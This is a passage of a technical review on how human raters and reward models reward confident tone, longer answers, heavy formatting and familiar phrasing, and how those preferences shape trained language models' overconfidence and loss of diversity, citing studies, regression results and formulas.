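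The cautious instruction also changed more than the tone, raising the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who gives this a low score is objecting to an unhelpful answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids the problem by assigning a tone at random, whether or not the text contains an error, and changing only marker words such as "might" and "definitely".

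An earlier part of the same work suggests how wrong answers get through. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the quality of 900 outputs and marked their errors, and the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A filter built on such ratings would reward a generator for guessing rather than refusing when it lacks the answer.

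### A dislike of hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters preferred plain answers, such as "It's Paris", to both emphatic and hedged ones in four datasets of preference pairs, one of them synthetic. Raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones, such as "I'm certain it's Paris". The researchers had expected raters to prefer emphatic answers, as they should if people like certainty for its own sake. Emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and so were hedges (5.02% against 4.47%). Raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. These differences are small, and the comparison didn't hold the rest of the answer constant.

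More recent work finds larger effects that depend on the setting. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find recurring differences between paired answers and estimated how each affected an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised the win rate by 8 points.

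In PRISM, a dataset whose participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, but declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14 points. These participants wanted the model to engage with the question without taking a firm side. In a fourth dataset, Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances had no significant effect. People therefore don't always prefer confident answers, and a developer who mixes these datasets will train on conflicting choices.

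These figures can't show whether people accept confident answers that are wrong. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and their results are correlations. The HH-RLHF result also combines uncertainty with deflection, so some of the 14 points may be a penalty for not answering at all.

Studies of reliance isolate the effect of tone more cleanly. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer later. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings as often as emphatic ones, which suggests that people treat an answer without a hedge as confident. This may explain why raters don't prefer emphatic phrases to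 plain ones.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the task with bilingual speakers, 45 for each language paired with English. Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, but readers discount those hedges, so the same number of hedges doesn't warn readers equally in every language.

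Rathi and colleagues multiplied these reliance rates by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the resulting risk of relying on a wrong answer was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That is plausible for obscure capitals, but the experiment couldn't test it because participants never saw the answers.

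*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration (2026)* tests acceptance more directly. Its 210 participants read exchanges in which a worker responded to instructions for placing puzzle pieces, and judged whether to accept the moves. Hedged messages lowered acceptance of correct moves from 79.0% to 73.7% but widened the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves, so acceptance of wrong moves must have fallen by more than 5 points. People therefore accepted more wrong moves when the messages sounded confident, and the hedges helped them tell right moves from wrong ones. But in an exploratory condition that added hedges when a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold, people accepted only 60.1% of correct moves and didn't become similarly better at telling right from wrong.

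### When is it reasonable to prefer a direct answer?

Someone who knows that a direct answer and a hedged one are both right should usually prefer the direct one, because the hedge adds nothing and may cause needless doubt. If both are wrong, the hedged one is better because the reader at least gets a warning. On a question without a correct answer, such as the ones PRISM's participants discussed, a definitive reply may be overconfident.

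A reviewer who can't check an answer has to judge it by its tone, and how well that works depends on the generator. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, strongly worded English answers from GPT-4o were wrong 11% of the time, compared with 38% for the smallest Llama model. A reviewer who trusted GPT-4o's confident answers would therefore usually have been right. But Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, found only a weak relationship between how assertive GPT-4o's explanations sounded and an internal measure of the model's certainty.

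A reviewer gains little by rejecting hedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a reviewer who knew nothing else would have some reason to prefer an unhedged answer. These figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong. Rejecting every hedged answer would lower this to only 40%, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

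That filter would also leave no hedged answers in the accepted set. The next generator would learn to answer without hedging, even when it could only guess. A preference that is reasonable in each comparison can therefore produce an overconfident model. To avoid this, the accepted set needs some examples in which the generator expresses uncertainty because it is likely to be wrong.

### Reward models penalise uncertainty

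*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models respond when only an answer's tone changes. Four of the models were recent and near the top of a public ranking. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of the right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When only the right answer had this opening, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the worst affected.

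The highest-ranked reward model did especially badly on school math. It preferred a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and the hedged version of a wrong answer to the plain version only 0.7% of the time. This preference for plain answers is much stronger than any in the human datasets. But there were exceptions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, another of the five models already preferred hedged wrong answers to plain ones 62.6% of the time.

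Fein and colleagues corrected the fault without retraining. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged these numbers over hedged answers and over the same answers stated plainly, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction, $p$, that roughly represents hedging. For each new answer they removed the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

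$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The reward model then computes its score from $h'$ as usual. Finding the direction takes only a few hundred examples per set of questions.

The correction almost eliminated the penalty. Across the five reward models, the effect of a hedge on accuracy now ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The correction also worked outside the multiple-choice questions. When the original and corrected reward models picked different responses on RewardBench 2, the corrected models' pick expressed more uncertainty, according to GPT-5.1.

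The correction also weakened a useful preference in the original reward models, which scored a plain right answer above a hedged right answer. The highest-ranked model had done this every time on the math questions it ranked correctly, but did so only 59.9% of the time after the correction. This would weaken a generator's incentive to state right answers without hedging.

A related test added labels of low, medium or high confidence to the answers. Removing the directions that correspond to these labels helped one reward model match confidence to correctness, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In the highest-ranked model it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing only half of the component along those directions avoided the loss. Some of what looks like bias is evidently useful information, so a developer would need to tune the correction for each reward model.

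It is less certain that reward models learn this bias from people. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on the datasets they had analysed, using only the openings of answers about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, the same order as in the raters' choices. By the usual training formula, a gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings means the model would choose the plain one almost every time, while people preferred it only slightly. Reward models could be exaggerating a mild human preference, though scores for openings may not carry over to complete answers.

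In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to identical answers. Reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, even for answers that raters had rejected. Preference datasets seldom contain such scores, so the models can't have copied this bias directly from human choices. They must have generalised from a preference for other signs of confidence or acquired the bias from the language models they were built on.

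### Do generators become overconfident?

Leng and colleagues also provide the best evidence that this bias reaches the generator. They took a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and trained it by reinforcement learning in several ways. They then measured its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, on six sets of questions. The model answered each set both directly and after reasoning step by step, giving twelve tests.

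The published figures for this model show calibration error falling in nine of the twelve tests after ordinary reinforcement learning, although the paper's summary says that this training made calibration worse. Error fell partly because accuracy rose. A model that always rates its confidence 9 out of 10 becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right. On school math with reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

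The result changed when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored stated confidence as well as the answer. Calibration error was higher than in the starting model in nine of the twelve tests. This fits the trait-shift formula, in which a filter can act directly on a trait only if the trait varies among the candidates.

They then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones, and repeated the training with the same prompts. When the generator answered directly, its calibration error was lower on all six sets than with the uncorrected reward model. Since only the reward model had changed, the original reward model's bias must have caused some of the overconfidence. But the experiment covers numerical confidence in a small model, and doesn't show that ordinary phrasing changes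 in the same way.

Comparisons between released models cover ordinary phrasing, but they are harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was fine-tuned on preference scores, at the same rated quality. They called this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways. The result still shows that a less assertive model can receive similar quality ratings.

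Zhou and colleagues compared models from the same families at different stages of training. When asked to express their certainty, the original models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the versions trained by reinforcement learning generally did the opposite. *Position* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

Supervised fine-tuning, the step that rejection sampling uses, has a less consistent effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of poor calibration. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations before and after supervised fine-tuning, and calibration got worse in 112 and better in 104. Its confidence scores were computed from the models' probabilities and repeated answers, so they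 don't measure whether the wording became more assertive. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't generally make models overconfident, and that the choice of training answers may matter more.

Zhou and colleagues found that text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned partly on samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7, used more hedges than emphatic phrases. This model shows what can happen when a generator imitates answers that people accepted, without a reward model. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reward models and reinforcement learning, used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The comparison is a reason not to assume that human ratings alone will make a generator overconfident, but it covers only one pair of models. Text-davinci-002 also learned from human-written demonstrations, which could have preserved its hedges, and its hedging could have declined without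 falling below its use of emphatic phrases.

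## How much do length and layout decide what is accepted?

Length is easier to study than confidence because a program can count words. In most datasets, people choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often. Reward models can amplify this preference, and generators trained against those models have learned to write much longer answers. Layout (headings, lists and bold type) has a separate effect that varies more between datasets.

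### Where the extra words came from

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They used three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum determined the preferred answer. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one from a prompt designed to make it worse, so no person chose between them. For each set, they trained a reward model and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

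After training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. They calculated the change in average reward within each band, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This average is the reward gain at equal length, and the rest of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands.

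| Dataset | How often the longer answer was preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Share of reward gain due to longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 98% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% |

The 98% figure for WebGPT is shaky because few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 85%. Stack's share is lower partly because its answers were already near the length limit.

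On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. If length and preference are normally distributed, that implies a correlation of about 0.18 between them, compared with 0.72 for the reward model. Selecting the best of eight answers would then increase length by about 0.25 standard deviations if people chose and by a full standard deviation if the reward model chose, according to the best-of-n formula. The comparison is rough because the two correlations come from different sets of answers, but it suggests that the reward model greatly exaggerated people's preference for longer answers.

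Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking the reward model's confidence on each training pair. Its predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. In most of the pairs it learned to predict confidently, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only on how close it came to a target length. Language models simulating human judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

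Selecting only for length, though, did not reliably produce answers that the simulated judges preferred. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it 57% of the time on Stack, but only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. On WebGPT and RLCD, the selected answers were longer than those from the model trained on the length formula, so that training must have changed something else that the judges liked, perhaps the amount of detail.

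No correction tested worked on all three datasets. One was to remove pairs of answers until the longer one won as often as the shorter. On Stack, this cut the average answer to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred the new model to the one trained the standard way 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting people's choices. On RLCD, the reward model still strongly favoured length.

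Another correction added pairs that matched an answer to the question with an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the reward model's correlation with length without hurting its accuracy, and the average answer fell from 230 to 139 tokens with almost no loss in the judges' ratings. On Stack, it improved the ratings but did not shorten the answers, and on RLCD it made answers longer and worse.

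### Newer models and judges

People still tend to choose the longer answer when they compare recent models. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application compared answers from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Answers that differ this much in length probably differ in content too. The effect is smaller in ordinary preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a "consistent but modest" length bias, and length alone couldn't separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

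Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues took right answers to school math questions, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to 477 words. They tested how often reward models preferred each version to a wrong answer of ordinary length. The oldest reward model chose the right answer more often when it was wordy, while several of the newer ones chose it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias with the same method they had used for hedging.

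### Layout and the minority who want paragraphs

Longer answers have more room for headings and lists, so a study of layout has to hold length constant. Movva and colleagues did this for votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Answers that used more headings, lists and bold type than their rival had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than answers that used less, which could mean winning about 60% of the time instead of 40%. In the Community Alignment dataset, the win rate was 48 points lower for answers that favored paragraphs over bullet points more than their rival did than for answers that did so less. Both figures are correlations, like the study's figures for hedging.

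Annotators in Community Alignment disagreed more about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists than about any other feature in the study. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The estimate comes from a statistical model that assumes preferences follow a bell curve, not from a direct count.

A majority vote would almost eliminate the style that this minority prefers. Suppose two answers differ only in layout and everyone picks the layout they like. If one randomly chosen annotator decides, the answer in paragraphs wins 18% of the time, which is the share of people who prefer paragraphs. If five annotators vote, it wins only when at least three of them prefer paragraphs, about 4% of the time. A generator trained on the accepted answers would rarely write in paragraphs.

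Developers could instead learn each person's preference. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations per annotator to learn that person's preferences for paragraphs and lists, which slightly improved predictions of their later choices.

### Are longer answers simply better?

A longer answer may contain an example, a warning or a step that the shorter one lacks. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, argues that style is part of what makes an answer useful. One of Lambert's examples is Starling Beta, a model whose answers became longer during preference training and which rose ten places on LMArena's leaderboard. Lambert concludes that the extra length helped raters. But this was in early 2024, before the leaderboard corrected for length, so raters may have preferred the answers for their length alone. Lambert also notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people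 who judge them quickly.

One way to test the effect of length is to compare answers of equal length. AdapAlpaca, a benchmark described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer under test. If a model's advantage disappears when the lengths match, it probably came from length or from whatever the extra length contained, but the test doesn't show which.

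*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges by padding answers without adding information and by cutting complete answers short. Only the padding test can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. A judge that scores only on length should rate the padded answer above the original, while one that scores only on quality should rate it the same or lower. Both should rate a complete answer above a shortened one.

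Three of the judges favoured padding, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. They also preferred complete answers 88% to 100% of the time, so they rewarded length as well as quality. Claude scored −0.12 for padding and preferred the complete answer 96% of the time. Repeating the test with people would show how much of people's preference for long answers remains when the extra words add nothing new.

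The third test checks what the longer answer adds. A researcher can list the claims that appear only in the longer answer and have someone with access to sources mark each one as correct and useful, correct but unnecessary, or wrong. If people prefer longer answers because they learn more from them, they should choose the longer answer much more often when the additions are useful. If they choose it about as often when the additions are wrong or unnecessary, length itself probably makes an answer more likely to be chosen. Ordinary reviewers shouldn't do the marking, because Hosking and colleagues found that they miss errors in assertive answers.

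### How style control works

LMArena's leaderboard estimates the effect of style from the votes themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, explains the method, which works as follows:

1. Give each model a strength, $\beta$. Without any correction, the chance that model A beats model B is $\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B)$.
2. For each vote, measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. The length difference is
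$$\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B},$$
where $\ell$ is the number of tokens. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. Then put the four differences on a common scale and call them $z$.
3. Find the strengths and the style coefficients, $\gamma$, that together best predict the votes:
$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z).$$
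4. Rank the models by $\beta$ alone, which predicts how they would do if their answers had the same style.

LMSYS ran the regression with length, with layout and with both:

| Included in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If length and lists are both measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer would win about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only about 51% of the time. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, so much of the apparent preference for lists reflects the length of the answers that contain them.

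These layout effects are much smaller than the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found on the same site. This may be partly because they treated all Markdown formatting as one feature and excluded questions with objective answers. They also controlled for the difference in word count, while LMSYS used the proportional difference, so the two methods may attribute different amounts of the effect to length.

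Some models moved many places when the regression included both length and layout. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Correcting only for length would have raised Claude 3 Opus just two places, so it had probably lost votes because of its plain layout. Scale AI found similar shifts among newer models. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th, and correcting for layout moved o3, which often answered without Markdown, from 9th to 5th.

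The preference for length was fairly stable at first. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), reported a length coefficient of 0.238 after adding emojis and emotional tone to the regression. But the effect of style depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently, so in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to showing rankings without the style correction by default.

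### What style control can't remove

If voters cared only about whether an answer explains its reasoning, and explanations made answers longer, the regression would still give length a positive coefficient. Style control would then penalise a model for explaining its reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials, which could vary length independently of content.

Liu (2026) analysed 98,000 LMArena votes and found that word count was the strongest predictor of the winner among 11 style features. Its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in votes between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other, while paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. Much of length's apparent advantage may therefore come from stronger models writing longer answers. Style control already accounts for each model's overall strength, but it can't separate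 the effect of length from the effect of any additional content in a longer answer.

Correcting a leaderboard for length leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on the winning answers still trains on the longer ones. Correcting the reward model can create new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that reward models usually rely on several correlated traits, so suppressing one can make training reinforce the others more. A developer who corrects for length therefore needs to check whether the answers accepted after the correction have more lists, a more confident tone or more agreement with the user than those accepted before.

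## Do people favour familiar phrasing, and does this make models repetitive?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and produced the same one each time, about a coffee that goes to the police because it got mugged. They attribute the repetition to the people whose choices were used to train the model. If people like familiar text, training on their choices will push a model towards the text that was already most familiar.

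The usual measure of familiarity is the probability that a base model gives to a text. A base model has had only the first round of training, on general text. Typicality bias is a preference for the more probable of two texts of equal quality.

People probably favour familiar phrasing mildly, although no study has held quality constant. The evidence that this bias makes models repetitive is weaker. Models lose much of their variety in supervised fine-tuning, before developers train them on preferences, and some of the words and names they repeat were rare in ordinary text.

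### From a liking for the familiar to a repeated joke

Zhang and colleagues start from two findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which is called the mere-exposure effect. They also tend to judge statements as truer and better when the statements have high processing fluency, meaning they are easy to take in. A reviewer comparing two answers quickly could therefore mistake ease of reading for quality.

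To work out what this would do to a model, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for an answer $x$ is

$$r(x)=u(x)+\alpha\log p(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is the answer's true quality, $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of giving it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

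$$E_\pi[r(x)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the new model, $\pi$, move further. The best possible $\pi$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The bias contributes $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p(x)}$ to this, which is the same as $p(x)^{\alpha/\beta}$, and so

$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model generates them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, so the trained model generates the first joke 77% of the time. At a power of 10, it generates the first joke 98% of the time.

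A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more faithfully. The effect should be strongest for jokes, stories and other requests with many equally good answers. When one answer is much better than the rest, quality has more influence on raters' choices.

### What the HelpSteer test measured

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and checked whether the base model's probabilities predicted which answer people had rated as more helpful.

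The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high when its advantage in probability was one standard deviation larger.

In four other collections of preference pairs, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because the pairs weren't matched on quality and GPT-4 labelled one of the collections.

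Even in HelpSteer, one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign clear writing a higher probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Increasing the randomness of the generator made its stories less predictable, but some of them stopped making sense. Choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories had the same problem.

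The two researchers then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories contained serious breaks in logic, such as a river that had vanished centuries ago but was also missing from the map. In those pairs, a reader may prefer the more predictable story just because it makes sense.

A second problem is that the theory uses the probability of a whole answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If 0.57 applied to whole answers, the power would be 6.7, and the 60:40 split between the two jokes would become 94:6. But for answers of 200 tokens, 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the whole answer, so the power is only 1.03 and the split becomes 60.3:39.7.

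The measured bias could still matter when answers differ a lot in typicality. With the same $\beta$, reinforcement learning raises the odds of 1.42 to the tenth power, so if one answer is one standard deviation more typical than another, the ratio of their probabilities would grow by a factor of 33. A generator that imitated answers accepted in proportion to the original odds would change that ratio by a factor of only 1.42 in one round. The HelpSteer estimate therefore supports a general drift towards typical wording, but doesn't explain why a model would settle on one of two almost equally typical jokes.

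Length may also account for part of the estimate, since the HelpSteer test didn't control for it. People somewhat prefer longer answers, and a longer answer can have a higher average probability per token because the opening words of a text are the hardest to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that very short stories looked unpredictable merely because they were short, and that this effect went away when the writing prompt was supplied along with the story.

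### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The paper's remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one answer gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a set with probabilities gives a typical set, which is more varied.

The researchers' clearest example is a request to name a US state. When asked directly, a model output California 95% of the time and Texas in nearly all the other cases. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with a probability for each, the average probabilities over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

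For creative writing, the researchers scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how much a model's answers differed in meaning, with 0 for identical meanings. They also tested simply asking the model for several answers, without probabilities.

| Task | One answer at a time | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
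| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for several answers with their probabilities raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for several answers alone produced most of that gain. The probabilities mattered more when people judged the results. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the diversity of poems at 1.90 when the model was asked for one answer, 2.07 when it was asked for several, and 2.39 when it was also asked for probabilities. For jokes, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

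Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, applied the idea to character names. They used 20 models to write stories in four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. Having the model write the story with blanks for the names and then propose sets of names with probabilities cut this rate by 89%. Keeping a running count of used names and steering away from them brought the total reduction to 95%. Lists of banned names worked badly, because the models repeated other names instead and used more invented ones.

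These results show that trained models can still produce varied answers, but they don't explain why the models became repetitive, because the remedy could work whatever the cause.

### Where models lose their variety

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tülu 3, an openly released model with 70 billion parameters, at each stage of its training. The poems scored 45.4 before any fine-tuning, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after direct preference optimisation. The preference stage roughly halved the remaining diversity, but about 70% of the total loss had already happened. If typicality bias caused most of the repetition, most of the loss should have happened during preference training.

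Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found a similar pattern with much simpler questions. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. For "Name a tree", 95% of all answers were "oak". In three model families with public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning was the training stage that moved models most towards the answers that most models give, and later stages changed little.

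Even when models lose variety during preference training, human judgement may not be the cause. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of the preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models paired an answer from one large model with an answer from a much smaller one, and nobody judged which was better.

Supervised fine-tuning could reduce variety because its example answers are alike. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base models of different sizes with their released instruction-tuned versions. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the trend reversed in the instruction-tuned versions. In the researchers' own training runs, variety fell as the models matched the fine-tuning data more closely, and adding more examples reduced it further. They attribute the reversal to larger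 models being better at copying the narrow range of the data.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys and measured how often two answers to the same question matched, comparing each model with people from the same demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human rate on every survey. With only a small amount of data, however, the model that started closest to the human rate rose to more than twice that rate on one survey, before coming back down with more data.

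The same team also fine-tuned the models on programs written by people. Before this, two models wrote more varied programs than people do and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning brought all four closer to the human level of variety.

Both sets of results make sense if fine-tuning pulls a model towards the variety of its training data, whether that is high or low. Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $C$ be the chance that two answers to one prompt match, $q$ the distribution of the training answers and $\pi$ the fine-tuned model. Then

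$$|C(q)-C(\pi)|\le\sqrt{D(q\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

Training on an accepted set reduces the divergence on the right, so a generator that imitates the set closely must end up about as varied as the set. Imitation doesn't reduce variety by itself, but if the filter keeps only the most typical answers, the generator will become less varied, and repeated rounds of selection can narrow it further. A developer can check for this problem before training by comparing how often answers match each other among the candidates and in the accepted set.

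The bias could reinforce itself if developers replace human reviewers with trained models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, using models from each training stage both to write stories and to judge them. The stories became more predictable after fine-tuning. Their surprise per token, measured by a base model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower than that of the base models' stories for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. Almost all of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

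Training hardly changed the models as judges. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though the study was too small to rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most. A model can therefore start to write more predictably without favouring predictability more when it judges. But these judges weren't people, or reward models trained on people's choices, so the result doesn't show what human reviewers prefer.

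Changing the question had a much larger effect. When asked which story was "more creative", one fine-tuned judge chose a randomly scrambled story over the original 87% of the time.

### Repeated phrases that were never common

A model can keep repeating something that is uncommon in other writing. Many models often write stories about a character named Elias, who is often a lighthouse keeper. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that the name is uncommon in literature, web text and the data used to fine-tune OLMo 3. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data contained any of the 11 unusual words that mark this kind of story. The models therefore weren't simply copying the most common pattern.

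In Parikh's study, the models' favourite words were also usually not the ones most common in ordinary text. When asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, though it was only the 113th most common of the 122 words they gave. The most popular answer was also the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories.

The theory is about how probable a base model finds a word after a particular prompt, and that probability could be high even for a word that is rare in general. But Parikh found that the models acquired their favourite word during supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias alone can't have produced this favourite, because raising a base model's probabilities to a power can only strengthen favourites it already has.

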